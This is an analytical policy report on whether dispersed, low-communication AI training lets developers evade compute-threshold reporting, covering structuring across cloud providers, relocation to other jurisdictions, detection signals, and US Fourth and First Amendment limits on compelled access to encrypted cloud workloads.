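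Internet training has grown fast from a tiny base. According to Epoch AI, the compute used in such projects increased 600,000-fold from 2020 to 2025, or about twentyfold a year, while frontier training compute grew about fivefold a year. If both trends continued, internet training would catch up in about five and a half years. Covenant-72B's training compute falls within the range Epoch AI gave for the largest runs of 2025, so growth in 2026 seems to have been well below twentyfold.

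Epoch AI doubted that the trend could last. It expected that engineers could solve the communication problem, but that projects would struggle to gather enough chips. Two older networks suggest how large a project might become. Folding@home's peak speed, sustained for 100 days, would yield about 2 × 10^25 operations, similar to the number used to train the leading models of 2023 and 2024. The Bitcoin network runs on about $30 billion of equipment. The same money could buy an AI data centre of about one gigawatt, enough for 3 × 10^27 operations.

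From these cases, Epoch AI estimated that the networks could grow 30 to 3,000 times larger, enough for another three to six years of growth at the current pace. It concluded that they were unlikely to reach frontier scale before 2030. The upper estimate assumes that AI projects could attract money on the scale of Bitcoin, which pays its participants in a currency they can sell. An AI project would have to earn money from its trained model before it could make similar payments.

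### Companies linking their own sites

Large AI companies face a different problem. They already own or rent enough chips but cannot always power them in one place. Kryś and colleagues list GPT-4.5 and Google's Gemini 1.5 as leading models trained in more than one data centre, though neither OpenAI nor Google has published the distances between the sites. An earlier Epoch AI study considered spreading a 10-gigawatt training run over 23 sites, or about 435 megawatts per site.

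Such companies can buy much faster links than volunteers. Kryś and colleagues point to "dark fibre", unused optical cable that already runs across the United States. A company with enough of it could exchange gradients at every step, as in a single data centre. Charles and colleagues calculated that ordinary training of a model with 405 billion weights would need a link of about 324 gigabits per second to keep the chips busy 95% of the time, while DiLoCo with an exchange every 300 steps would need about 13.

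Google DeepMind (2026) reports using Decoupled DiLoCo to train a model with 12 billion weights across four US regions, over slower links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. The model is small by 2026 standards, but the training run shows that one company can use the method between real data centres.

Low-communication training also lets a company use spare chips that are available for only part of the day. In experiments reported in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, temporarily adding up to three times the original capacity cut training time by 38%, with the same total compute and no clear loss of quality. The same additions cut training time by only 20% with conventional training, which lost time whenever chips joined or left.

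Training runs that link large data centres by dedicated fibre are easier to observe than runs conducted over the internet, despite the distances between sites. Epoch AI notes that a government can readily track such sites, especially when a few companies operate them.

### Why reinforcement learning and fine-tuning disperse more easily

Pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text, is the hardest stage to spread across distant data centres. Developers improve the model afterwards, in post-training. One method is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems, a program scores its answers, and the developer adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely.

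Most of the machines only produce answers, which they can do without communicating with one another. Each needs the current weights and sends back text. An answer of 10,000 tokens is about 40 kilobytes, while a gradient for a model with 32 billion weights is 64 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight. If a machine disconnects, the run loses a few answers and continues.

The new weights still have to reach every machine. At 1 gigabit per second, 64 gigabytes take about eight and a half minutes to download. In asynchronous reinforcement learning, the machines keep producing answers with an older version while they wait. Epoch AI says the version in use is often two to five steps out of date.

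INTELLECT-2 was the largest dispersed run of this kind that Epoch AI had found by December 2025. Prime Intellect started with QwQ-32B, an existing model with 32 billion weights, and collected answers from more than 800 machines. A separate group of machines used those answers to train the model. Producing the answers took about four times as much compute as the training, so about 80% of the computation could take place on machines that never exchanged gradients.

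The scoring method helps explain the imbalance. For each problem, the model produces a group of answers, and the program compares each answer's score with the group's average. If two of four answers are correct, those two score above the average and training makes them more likely. If all four are correct, none scores above the average and the model learns nothing from them. INTELLECT-2 discarded such groups, so its machines had to produce more answers for each training step.

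INTELLECT-2 is better evidence that training this way is feasible than that it produces a good model. Kryś and colleagues note that in later tests INTELLECT-2 seemed to perform worse than the model it started from. The cause could be the dispersed training or a more general weakness in this kind of reinforcement learning. Prime Intellect did the post-training for INTELLECT-3, a larger successor, in a centralised setting.

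Fine-tuning, which trains an existing model on a smaller set of examples, is easy to spread across data centres because it takes far fewer steps than pre-training and so needs fewer exchanges. Adapters can also make each exchange very small. But fine-tuning is often small enough that developers don't need to spread it out. Lidin and colleagues fine-tuned Covenant-72B on 14.8 billion tokens, separately from its pre-training run over the internet, using about 6.4 × 10^21 operations, just over 1% of the compute for pre-training.

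## How far dispersed training escapes compute thresholds

Low-communication training lets a developer split one run across several companies' machines, so that no company has records of the whole run. Whether this lets the developer avoid a compute threshold depends mainly on how many companies it would need and on what else would reveal the run.

### Structuring, from cash to compute

US banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000 to the government. Splitting a larger sum into smaller transactions to avoid the report is called structuring, and it is illegal. FFIEC's *Appendix G*, part of the manual that US bank examiners use, explains that the ban applies whether the transactions take place at one bank or several, on one day or many. The transactions are illegal only if they are meant to avoid the report. A customer who deposits $9,900 on Monday and $9,900 on Wednesday may have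 an innocent reason, so a bank that notices should check the account's history before drawing conclusions. According to FinCEN, the Treasury bureau that enforces the rule, structuring is punishable by up to five years in prison and a fine of up to $250,000.

Congress made structuring, or splitting up transactions to avoid reporting, a crime in 1986, according to Bipartisan Policy Center's *Casting a Wide Net*. Egan and Heim date the offence to the PATRIOT Act of 2001, but that law only extended it. They write that regulators did not enforce the reporting rule from 1972 to 1985 and that few banks complied. After a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985, banks filed far more reports and customers tried harder to avoid them. No developer is publicly known to have split up a training run to avoid reporting, which is unsurprising while no general rule requires cloud companies to report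 large runs.

Splitting a training run to stay under a compute threshold is harder than splitting a cash deposit to stay under a reporting limit, because separately trained models don't add up to one large model. The parts have to exchange updates, which makes training somewhat less efficient and creates network traffic between the sites. Heim and colleagues also considered a developer that starts training a model with one provider and continues with another. They advised providers to record how fast a customer computes as well as the total compute used, because a high rate is visible even if the customer leaves early.

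Splitting a training run doesn't change the developer's own duties. The 2023 US order counted all the operations used to train a model, wherever the machines were, and the EU's AI Act does the same. A developer that splits a run and doesn't report it still breaks such a rule, though the breach is harder to notice. A rule based on the size of a single cluster or customer account is easier to avoid, because after a split it may not apply to anyone.

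### What one provider can connect

A cloud company can usually add up a customer's compute use across its own sites, because it has a single set of billing records and knows which of its machines can exchange data. Heim and colleagues considered detection relatively straightforward in this case. A customer could open accounts under several names, but Egan and Heim thought providers probably already looked for this, to stop people from evading their terms of service. Shell companies that hide the real owner are a harder problem.

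Once a second company hosts part of the run, neither company can calculate the run's total compute alone. Each can see that its customer exchanges large amounts of data with outside addresses, but not what the machines at those addresses are doing. Kryś and colleagues thought that the volume and destination of the traffic might reveal a divided run, but that detecting one would be difficult unless cloud companies shared information. They added that a determined developer could probably disguise the pattern. US competition law may restrict such information sharing, since the companies are rivals and the records describe their largest customers.

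Resale also complicates reporting. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that Microsoft rents some capacity from "neoclouds", newer and smaller companies that specialise in AI computing, and then rents it to its own customers. The neocloud has the machines, while Microsoft has the customer's name and billing details. Unless a rule specifies which of them counts as the provider, the two could report the same operations twice or not at all.

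### The ten-provider argument

Heim and colleagues argued in 2024 that a well-chosen threshold would make "structuring", or splitting a training run among providers to stay below the threshold, impractical. They assumed that each new generation of leading models needs about ten times as much compute as the last. If a government sets the threshold just above the compute used for today's models, a next-generation training run will exceed it roughly tenfold, and the developer will need more than ten providers to keep each one's share below it. In general, a run of C operations needs more than C/T providers to stay below a threshold of T operations at each one.

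The table applies this to the EU threshold and the revoked US order's threshold, assuming equal shares and no loss of efficiency. According to Epoch AI, xAI's Grok 4 had the largest known training run as of July 2026.

| Training run | Operations | Providers needed at a threshold of 10^25 | Providers needed at a threshold of 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 400-billion-weight example | 3.6 × 10^25 | 4 | 1 (already below) |
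| Grok 4 | about 5 × 10^26 | more than 50 | more than 5 |
| Ten times the 2023 US threshold | 10^27 | more than 100 | more than 10 |
| Ten times Grok 4 | about 5 × 10^27 | more than 500 | more than 50 |

Dispersed training wastes some compute, so it takes more operations and more providers to match a central run. Epoch AI roughly estimated that going from one site to eight is like losing a third of the compute. With a loss of that size, matching a central run of 10^27 operations would take 1.5 × 10^27, and so at least 16 providers instead of 11. The loss could be much smaller, since Charles and colleagues found only a slight penalty when they divided the training of larger models among four copies.

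Each share would still be a very large order. Just under 10^26 operations would take about 38,000 H100s running for 90 days, or 83 million chip-hours, which would cost $166 million at an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour. Egan and Heim note that even orders in the tens of millions of dollars usually involve negotiations with a provider's sales team. The developer would need at least eleven deals of this size, all covering the same months if the parts are to train together.

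### What has changed since 2024

The argument relies on large providers being scarce. Ownership has become more concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. But the total has grown so much that the remaining 29% is also very large. Epoch AI put the total at the end of 2025 at roughly 12 to 16 million "H100-equivalents", the number of H100 chips that would provide the same computing power. The remaining 29% would then be about 3.5 to 4.6 million, or 90 to 120 times the 38,000 needed for one share.

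Much of this capacity is not for rent, because AI developers and Chinese companies own some of it for their own use. Epoch AI says neoclouds are probably the most important of the other owners. Structure Research, a market-research company, tracks 14 companies individually and another 38 neoclouds and government-backed operators as a group. Perhaps few of them have tens of thousands of chips to spare at any one time. But faster chips reduce the number required, since about 17,000 B200s can do the work of 38,000 H100s in the 16-bit format.

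*Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare*, a 2025 article in the AI policy publication Transformer, reported that only around a dozen companies owned data centres that could deliver the compute for a leading model. That count covers companies able to host a whole run, but structuring can also use companies able to host only a tenth of one, so the relevant number is higher. Finding eleven suitable providers is probably easier than in 2024, though it is still difficult to do unnoticed.

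The tenfold jump between generations has come slowly. In February 2025, xAI's Grok 3 became the first model known to exceed 10^26 operations, according to Epoch AI, and Grok 4 used about five times that threshold. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* explains why companies held back from runs of 10^27 operations. By an estimate it cites, such a run would take at least 200,000 chips. OpenAI, which had about 500,000, would have had to spend three months using around half of them, chips it needed to answer users' requests and run experiments.

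A developer that increases compute in smaller steps needs fewer providers, and two could be enough for a model just above the threshold. The longer trend supports the argument better. Epoch AI finds that the compute used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, a tenfold increase takes about 17 months.

If the threshold stays fixed while models grow, structuring becomes harder for the leading developers. If training compute grows fivefold a year, a developer whose run requires more than ten providers this year would need more than 50 for next year's. But a fixed threshold also covers more models over time. Extrapolating past trends, Epoch AI projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 operations by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030.

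Egan and Heim expected nearly all customers to be either far below the threshold or far above it, so a customer just below it would stand out. That safeguard would also weaken as more developers train models of about that size. A government can raise the threshold to keep the number of covered developers manageable, but then models that were among the most capable a year or two earlier will fall below it.

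### Capability that arrives below the threshold

Dean Ball described a dilemma in setting compute thresholds in *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, a late-2024 essay in the newsletter Hyperdimensional. If the threshold stays fixed, it gradually covers start-ups and other small developers as compute gets cheaper. If it rises, it misses increasingly capable models, because developers also learn to get more from the same compute.

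Ball gave the example of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. Eighteen months later, models with 8 billion weights matched the original version on important benchmarks. Training a model of that size on 15 trillion tokens takes 7.2 × 10^23 operations, about a fourteenth of the EU's threshold. Matching GPT-4 on benchmarks doesn't mean matching it at everything, but the compute needed to reach a given benchmark score is clearly falling.

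Suppose that better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability by two-thirds every year. A model that takes 10^27 operations to train today would take less than 10^26 in a little over two years. A developer willing to wait that long would not need structuring, because it could train the model in one data centre, under its own name, without crossing the threshold.

A model can also become more capable by computing for longer when it answers. OpenAI's o1 models, released in September 2024, work through a problem at length before replying. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed that month, was intended for the next generation of leading models, but Ball thought the first two o1 models would probably not have counted as covered models.

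Egan and Heim anticipated part of this. They wanted the government to review the threshold regularly and lower it if training became more efficient, or raise it if society got better at handling the risks. They also accepted that some specialised models that could help with biological or chemical weapons need so little compute that a threshold low enough to catch them would give regulators more reports than they could handle. Such models would escape a workable threshold whether or not their training was dispersed.

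### The dispute over dispersal

Ball thought dispersal would weaken thresholds further, because anyone who wants to avoid identity checks can use a published limit to work out how small each piece must be. He listed open questions in 2024, including whether developers could split a run among data centres with different owners or combine different types of chip. Both have since worked on a small scale. Covenant-72B was trained on the machines of at least 70 participants, and Li and colleagues trained one model on chips from three manufacturers. Ball also expected the Commerce Department to complete its rule on cloud customers, but no final version is known.

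The researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz told Transformer that such fears were overstated. A government can track the chip purchases of the few companies that could train a leading model, however many buildings they use, and cloud companies know who rents large amounts of compute. The article adds that money, suitable sites and chips are scarce, that each data centre would still be too big to hide, and that laying fibre-optic cables between them would be conspicuous.

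The point about cables is the weakest of these. It applies to ordinary training, but Google DeepMind's later run across four US regions used links of only 2 to 5 gigabits per second, which need no special construction. Transformer itself warned that reinforcement learning, which needs less communication, might make large facilities and cables less necessary.

Kryś and colleagues were more worried than Heim and Pilz about detection, partly because work on identity checks and workload monitoring was progressing too slowly. They were unsure how likely anyone was to attempt structuring. They also worried about how to shut a model down. Anyone can copy a model whose weights are public, but running it for many users still takes specialised chips, usually in large data centres that a government can find. A network whose participants coordinate directly with one another might give the government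 no such place to intervene, during training or afterwards.

Even so, Kryś and colleagues expected export controls on chips to remain useful, because a dispersed run needs as many chips as a central one. Large companies can also adopt any improvement that a decentralised project discovers. Decentralised projects have also fallen short of their ambitions. The most prominent start-ups had raised about $145 million by July 2025, and the stated aim was to train models as good as OpenAI's o3 by the end of that year. In 2026, the largest public run over the internet produced a model comparable with one from 2023.

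*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) concludes that dispersed training can undermine rules based on cluster size, at a cost that rises steeply with scale.

Milton Mueller, a scholar of internet governance at the Georgia Institute of Technology, rejects the whole approach. He argues in *Rethinking AI Governance* (2024) that "AI" is a loose name for applications of ordinary computing, which depend on devices, networks, data and software worldwide. No state has authority over all of these. He concludes in *It's Just Distributed Computing* that governing AI as a general capability "means total control of distributed computing". He would instead regulate particular applications of machine learning.

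Ansari calls this the strongest sceptical position in the literature and warns that leading training runs could become physically undetectable within a decade if dispersed training keeps scaling. Mueller's claim goes too far as a description of compute thresholds today. A threshold of 10^26 operations concerns customers that buy tens of millions of chip-hours, and a government can watch those few customers without controlling everyone else's computers. His objection becomes stronger if capable models need much less compute, because an effective threshold would then have to cover many more machines. His alternative also has a gap, because a rule about applications does little about a developer that trains a dangerous model and never openly offers it to anyone.

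The need to acquire so many chips still limits how well dispersal can hide the training of the largest models. Thresholds are becoming less effective faster for smaller models, more because of better training methods than because developers split up training to stay under the thresholds.

### Moving to a laxer jurisdiction

A developer can also avoid a threshold by training in a country that doesn't have one. Cloud machines are used remotely, so the developer can move the training abroad without moving its offices or staff. Heim and colleagues warned that strict rules in one country could push the riskiest projects to places with less scrutiny. They thought some governments might welcome the business, much as Ireland used low corporate taxes to attract multinationals.

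In October 2023, developers could rent the most powerful AI chips in few places. Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, in *Compute North vs. Compute South*, mapped where six large American and Chinese cloud companies offered AI chips that month. Of the companies' 187 cloud regions (local groups of data centres), 101 offered such chips, in 30 countries. Only nine regions had the H100, then the most powerful chip; eight were in the United States and one was in the Netherlands. China had more regions with AI chips than the United States, 27 against 22, but most of China's relied on a chip from 2017.

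The survey recorded which chips each region offered but not how many, and left out private data centres and Google's own chips. The map has probably changed a lot since. Heim and colleagues noted in 2024 that India, Britain and Japan were exploring ways to build up national capacity, which could also make them less interested in common rules.

Moving the work abroad doesn't always take it beyond US law. Many overseas data centres belong to American companies, and the 2024 draft rule would have also covered their foreign resellers. The export rule in force since November 2026 applies to foreign data centres through the chips they buy, but only where the customers have headquarters in certain countries. The EU's AI Act applies to developers that put a model on the European market, wherever they trained it.

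A developer that keeps its model to itself is harder to regulate. Lehdonvirta and colleagues note that a state may struggle to enforce its laws on computers abroad, and that other states may contest the attempt. If a training run is spread over several countries, each government can obtain only part of the records. Combining the records may conflict with privacy law. The EU's highest court has already struck down two agreements on transferring personal data to the United States.

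### Four kinds of developer

How much dispersal weakens oversight also depends on who is training the model. The table compares four cases.

| Developer | Did cloud oversight reach it to begin with? | What dispersal adds | What still gives it away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteer network | Only where members rent their chips | Makes the run possible at all | Public recruitment, software and payments |
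| Start-up | Yes, if it rents its chips | Divides the bill among providers | Investors, contracts and staff |
| Large company with its own data centres | No, since it has no outside provider | More power and chips for one run | Chip purchases, power, construction and staff |
| State | Only where it rents from foreign companies | Lets it combine chips from smaller sites | Chip imports, power and specialist staff |

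A volunteer network is easy to find because it has to attract strangers, and the existing projects all have organisers whom a regulator can contact. These projects are far too small to reach a general compute threshold. A run of 10^26 operations would need about 200 times the compute used to train Covenant-72B.

Structuring would make the most difference for a start-up, since cloud companies otherwise have a full record of its work. Money is the main obstacle. At $2 per chip-hour, a single run of 10^26 operations would cost more than the $145 million that the leading decentralised-training start-ups had raised in total. Egan and Heim add that developing a model can take two to four times as much compute as the final training run, because of the experiments involved. Investors would also expect the start-up to explain how it had spent several hundred million dollars.

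A start-up with lawful aims also has little reason to disperse its training to avoid reporting. The report required under the 2024 draft would have been a small burden compared with the cost of extra compute and a dozen contracts. The incentive would be greater if the government could delay or forbid a run after receiving the report.

Cloud oversight never covered large companies with their own data centres. xAI trained Grok 3 and Grok 4 on its own machines, so no cloud company could have reported either. Spreading training across sites helps such companies find enough electricity, and they do it fairly openly. The analyst Dylan Patel, quoted in Transformer, said Microsoft had signed contracts worth more than $10 billion with fibre companies to connect its data centres.

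Outsiders can estimate the size of these companies' fleets, as Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) does for five of the leading developers. Such an estimate shows that a company could have trained a model above the threshold, but not that it did. To find out whether it did, a government depends on the company's own reports, inspections or employees who speak up.

A state that trains a model on its own territory doesn't have to answer to foreign regulators, but it still needs electricity. The 38,000 H100s in the example are rated at 700 watts each, or 27 megawatts together, and Epoch AI says an AI data centre typically draws about twice the rated power of its chips. A run of 10^26 operations in 90 days would therefore need about 53 megawatts, and a run of 10^27 would need about 530 megawatts. If the larger run were divided among eleven sites, each would draw about 48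 megawatts, roughly the consumption of 40,000 households.

A site of that size is hard to hide but not unusual. Egan and Heim cited an estimate that between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide have a capacity above 10 megawatts, most of them unconnected with AI. Another government can therefore use power consumption to decide where to look, but not to determine which sites are being used to train the same model.

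Chip imports are more revealing, because few companies make the most advanced chips. One expert told Lehdonvirta and colleagues that if restricted chips were reaching China unofficially, they were probably going to private clusters, since a public cloud company caught using them could lose its business with NVIDIA. Cloud companies' records would not show those chips, whether a state kept them at one site or spread them across many.

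## Whether US law allows compelled access to encrypted workloads

US law probably lets the government require cloud companies to report who their customers are and how much compute they use. It is less likely to let officials read customers' training data without a warrant. No court has ruled on any form of compute monitoring, and whether the government could order a company to build a way past its own encryption is unsettled. Lu's note makes the most detailed constitutional case against such an order. A June 2026 Supreme Court ruling strengthens her privacy argument, but a February 2026 appeals court ruling weakens her argument that forced decryption is forced speech.

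Lu argues against a rule stricter than the January 2024 draft, which did not require providers to search for training runs or decrypt anything. But she reasons that the draft's test of a model's capabilities would have led providers to examine their customers' data.

### When a cloud company becomes the government's agent

The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches by the government. It does not restrict private companies, so a provider may read a customer's files for its own reasons and pass on what it finds. But if the provider searches mainly to help the government, courts treat it as the government's agent and the amendment applies.

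The Supreme Court has set no clear test for when a company that searches its customers' data is acting as a government agent. Some appeals courts ask whether the government knew about the search and whether the company meant to help the government. Others ask whether the government compelled the search. Most of the relevant cases involve images of child sexual abuse. Federal law requires online platforms to report these images if they find them, but not to look for them. In 2020, the Sixth Circuit federal appeals court held that Google was not a government agent when it scanned customers' files for known images, because no law compelled the scan.

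By the same reasoning, Lu concludes that the 2024 draft would not have turned cloud companies into government agents, though a duty to inspect training data probably would. A company's claim to be inspecting for its own reasons would be hard to believe if it had never examined customers' models before the law required it and sold services designed to prevent it from doing so, even if its terms of service already forbade malicious uses.

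If a provider's software flags a customer's job and no employee looks at it, officials may need a warrant to open the customer's files. The Ninth and Tenth Circuits have required one for files that nobody at the company has viewed, while the Fifth and Sixth have not. The Sixth Circuit reasoned that Google's image matching was reliable enough that officials would learn nothing new by looking. That reasoning would not cover the workload classifiers tested so far, which can indicate that a customer is training a model but not what the model is for, so an official who opened the training data would learn much more than the classifier had detected.

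### Whether encryption makes data private

Under the Constitution, a search usually occurs when the government intrudes on an expectation of privacy that a person actually holds and that society accepts as reasonable. A customer that encrypts its data clearly expects privacy. Lu argues that this expectation is reasonable because encrypting data is like locking a briefcase, which courts have accepted as a way of keeping the contents private. One federal district court has likened encrypted files to items in an opaque container.

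The legal scholar Orin Kerr argued in 2001 that encryption cannot create a reasonable expectation of privacy. He compared it to writing in code or a foreign language, which the Fourth Amendment has never protected from anyone who can work out the meaning. His critics reply that a reader can learn a language or guess a simple code but cannot realistically guess a modern encryption key, so encryption works more like a lock.

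Lu adds that the Supreme Court has since become more protective of digital information. In *Riley v. California* (2014), it required police to get a warrant before searching the phone of someone they had arrested, because phones contain so much sensitive material. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), it held that obtaining seven days of a suspect's location records from a phone company was a search.

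In *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court went further, ruling six to three that police conducted a search when they obtained phone location records from Google. They were investigating a credit union robbery and had a warrant requiring Google to supply the records of every phone within 150 metres around the time of the crime. The court compared the records to "emails, documents, photographs, or calendars", which users reasonably regard as their own even when a company stores them. The government argued that two hours of records were too little to count as a search, but the majority replied that the Fourth Amendment applies however much or little officials obtain.

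*The Fourth Amendment Moves to the Cloud* (2026), an analysis by the law firm WilmerHale, says the ruling's reasoning could protect many kinds of personal data in the cloud, although the ruling itself covers only location records. If courts extend it to customers' files in general, Kerr's objection will matter much less, because the files would be private even without encryption.

A company's training data may still get less protection than a person's movements. Much of it can come from public web pages, though health and financial data are more sensitive. Foreign customers, the subject of the 2024 draft, may have no Fourth Amendment protection. In *United States v. Verdugo-Urquidez* (1990), the Supreme Court held that the amendment did not cover a search of a Mexican citizen's property in Mexico, because he had no significant voluntary connection to the United States. Courts have not settled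 whether the same applies to such a person's files on American servers.

Even where the Fourth Amendment applies, officials can search with a warrant. A judge may issue one only if there is probable cause to expect evidence of a crime, and the warrant must describe what officials may search. Warrants therefore suit an investigation of one suspicious developer, but not routine inspection of every large training run, since most customers would not be under suspicion.

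A warrant also yields only what the company has. In July 2025, Google moved users' location histories from its servers to their devices, and told the court it could no longer answer warrants like the one in *Chatrie*. Self-managed encryption has a similar effect, because a provider without the key can obey a warrant in full by handing over files the government can't read.

### Why billing records get less protection

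Under the third-party doctrine, people generally lose Fourth Amendment protection for information they voluntarily give to a company. The doctrine comes from two Supreme Court cases. *United States v. Miller* (1976) concerned a bank's records of a customer's cheques and deposits, and *Smith v. Maryland* (1979) concerned the numbers a telephone customer had dialled. In *Smith*, the court distinguished the numbers from the conversations.

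Lu applies this distinction to cloud computing. Records of how much compute a customer bought, which machines it received and how long it used them resemble dialled numbers, so the government could probably obtain them without a warrant. The training data and the model resemble the conversation. She adds that several appeals courts have found no reasonable expectation of privacy in an IP address.

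*Chatrie* narrowed the third-party doctrine but left both older cases in force. In dissent, Justice Samuel Alito warned that the majority's logic might eventually cover a person's Amazon purchases. A cloud bill is also a record of purchases, so if he is right, the government could one day need a warrant even for records of chip-hours. According to WilmerHale, Alito accepted that the ruling had not yet changed the law on purchase records. Chip-hours also reveal much less about a person's private life than a map of their movements.

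Detailed readings from the machines are harder to classify. Providers already collect some of them to keep their services running, so they resemble business records. But the most detailed readings can also reveal a job's contents. In *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), the Supreme Court held that measuring heat from a house was a search, even if it revealed nothing intimate. The decision relied heavily on the special protection of the home, so it may not help a company in a data centre. Still, a court could reasonably treat taking power measurements detailed enough to reveal a model's weights as reading the model.

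### Consent in the terms of service

A search needs no warrant if the person concerned consents, but courts disagree about whether accepting a company's terms of service counts as consent. In *United States v. Bohannon* (2020), a federal court in California held that a Microsoft customer had consented to a scan of his stored files by accepting terms that let the company examine those files to enforce its rules. In *United States v. Warshak* (2010), the Sixth Circuit held that customers kept their expectation of privacy in their email even though the terms gave the provider a right of access. The court compared this to physical spaces, where people can expect privacy even if others have permission to enter.

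A New York federal court took a middle position in *United States v. DiTomasso* (2014). It found consent where the provider clearly warned users in its terms that it would actively help the police, but not where it only mentioned law enforcement in passing. Lu reports that Amazon, Microsoft and Google give customers control of their data under their terms, and that none of the three says there that it will monitor content for law enforcement. She therefore thinks customers have probably not consented to inspection.

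Providers could change those terms, and clearer ones might have more effect on large cloud customers than on ordinary users. Lu argues partly that most people don't read terms of service, but this is less persuasive for a developer spending $100 million on compute, which will have lawyers negotiating its contract. If a law forced every provider to insert the same clause, however, the customer would have no real alternative, and a court might doubt that its consent was voluntary.

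### Reports of fact and reports of opinion

The First Amendment protects people and companies from being forced to speak as well as from being silenced. Governments still require many disclosures, from ingredients to financial accounts. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the Supreme Court upheld a rule requiring lawyers who advertised "no win, no fee" services to warn clients that they might still owe costs. Courts now generally allow a required commercial disclosure if it is purely factual and uncontroversial, serves a legitimate purpose and is not unduly burdensome.

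Lu expects reports of a customer's name, payment details and compute use to pass this test. Providers already collect the information, and national security would almost certainly count as a good enough reason. The rule's wording could matter, though, and one that asked for chip-hours would be easier to defend than one that asked for the number of operations, because chip-hours are a plain fact and the number of operations is partly an estimate.

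A duty to report models with "potential capabilities" for malicious use is more vulnerable to challenge. The provider would have to decide what the model was for, which activities were malicious and whether the model could perform them. Lu argues that such judgments are not purely factual, so a court might apply a stricter test. She cites a 2023 Ninth Circuit ruling on cancer warnings, which found that calling a substance carcinogenic is controversial if no strong scientific consensus supports the statement. In 2024 the same court blocked parts of a California law that required social media companies to report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech. It found that the reports probably compelled the companies to express opinions.

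### Apple, the FBI and orders to write software

If a provider cannot read a customer's data, the government could order it to create a way to do so. The best-known attempt came in 2016, when the FBI wanted to unlock an iPhone used by one of the attackers in a mass shooting in San Bernardino, California. A federal judge ordered Apple to help by writing software to bypass the phone's security features. Apple asked the court to cancel the order, arguing among other things that it compelled speech. Before the court decided, the FBI paid an outside company to break into the phone.

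Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio point out in *Legal Challenges to Compute Governance* (2024) that the dispute left the legal question "in limbo". Another federal judge, in New York, refused a similar request in 2016, but decided only that the All Writs Act of 1789, which the government relied on, did not authorise the order. A new statute requiring access to cloud data could avoid that objection, but the constitutional objection would remain.

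For most cloud customers today, the provider could read the data in the machine's memory during training, without writing decryption software. If the customer uses confidential computing, the provider would probably need help from NVIDIA, Intel or AMD, because these companies control the firmware and the reference values that customers use to check it. An order to weaken the chips could affect customers of every cloud company that uses them, including companies in other countries.

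Lu argues that such an order would compel speech, starting from two cases about encryption. In *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* (1999), the Ninth Circuit held that the encryption source code a professor wanted to publish was speech, because cryptographers use code to express ideas. The court later withdrew the decision for a rehearing that never took place. The Sixth Circuit reached a similar conclusion in *Junger v. Daley* (2000). Lu argues that a cloud company's encryption also expresses its position on privacy. Microsoft, for example, publicly says it does not build backdoors, meaning deliberate ways around its own security. In Lu's view, forcing it to build one would make it express a message it rejects.

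On this view, the order would have to pass strict scrutiny, the most demanding constitutional test. The government would need a compelling interest and a narrowly tailored law, one that restricts no more speech than necessary.

### Whether a decryption tool is speech

The main difficulty for this argument is that a decryption tool is written to perform a function. In *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, decided in February 2026, the Third Circuit considered a state law that bars giving unlicensed people computer files for 3D-printing guns. The company challenging the law argued that all code is speech, but the court held that the First Amendment does not cover purely functional code. It dismissed the case because the company had not explained what its files did or what ideas they expressed. The decision upheld a 2023 ruling that Lu had cited for the difference between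 expressive and functional code.

The court listed what judges should consider, which *Is Code Protected Speech?* (2026) describes as a five-factor test:

- the technical form of the code, such as source code that people can read or object code meant for machines;
- how people use it;
- who is communicating with whom;
- whether its purpose is to perform a task, express an idea or both;
- what, if anything, it communicates.

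A decryption tool for a cloud company would do badly on most of these. Engineers would write it in readable source code, but they would probably keep it secret and run it on the company's own machines to decrypt data. The company's privacy promises are certainly speech, but they are in ordinary English. The company could withdraw them and tell customers that the law now requires a backdoor, unless the government also ordered it to keep quiet. Such an order would raise a separate First Amendment problem.

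The Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act of 1994 also sets a precedent for surveillance by design. It requires telephone companies to build networks that the police can wiretap with legal authority. No court is known to have struck it down as compelled speech. The Act does not require a company to decrypt a customer's communications unless it supplied the encryption and has the means to undo it.

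Lu's argument can still be defended against the Third Circuit's ruling. New Jersey restricted the distribution of existing files, so the court did not decide whether a government may force engineers to write new code. Its decisions also do not bind courts in Washington State or California, where Amazon, Microsoft and Google have their headquarters. Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) suggests that the ruling improved technology companies' chances, because the court accepted that code can sometimes be speech.

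The Supreme Court may settle part of the question. Defense Distributed asked it for a review in August 2026 (U.S. Supreme Court, *Defense Distributed, et al., Petitioners v. Jennifer Davenport*, 2026). Edwards (2026), in *SCOTUS Directs New Jersey AG to Respond in 'Code Is Speech' Case*, reports that the court told New Jersey to respond to the request. It is not known whether the court has decided to hear the case.

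### How the workarounds count against a backdoor

Lu questions whether a general backdoor would be narrowly tailored. It would expose a vast amount of data, very little of it about dangerous models, and the people the government most wanted to catch could avoid it by using federated learning or managing their own encryption. She contrasts this with the San Bernardino order, which the government said concerned a single phone in a criminal investigation.

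Suppose 1,000 customers use an encrypted cloud service and ten of them are training dangerous models. A new law requires a backdoor, and eight of the ten move their work elsewhere. The government can then read the data of 990 innocent customers to find the two that stayed. If the eight had been unable to avoid the backdoor, the government would have found all ten, but it would still have been able to read the innocent customers' data.

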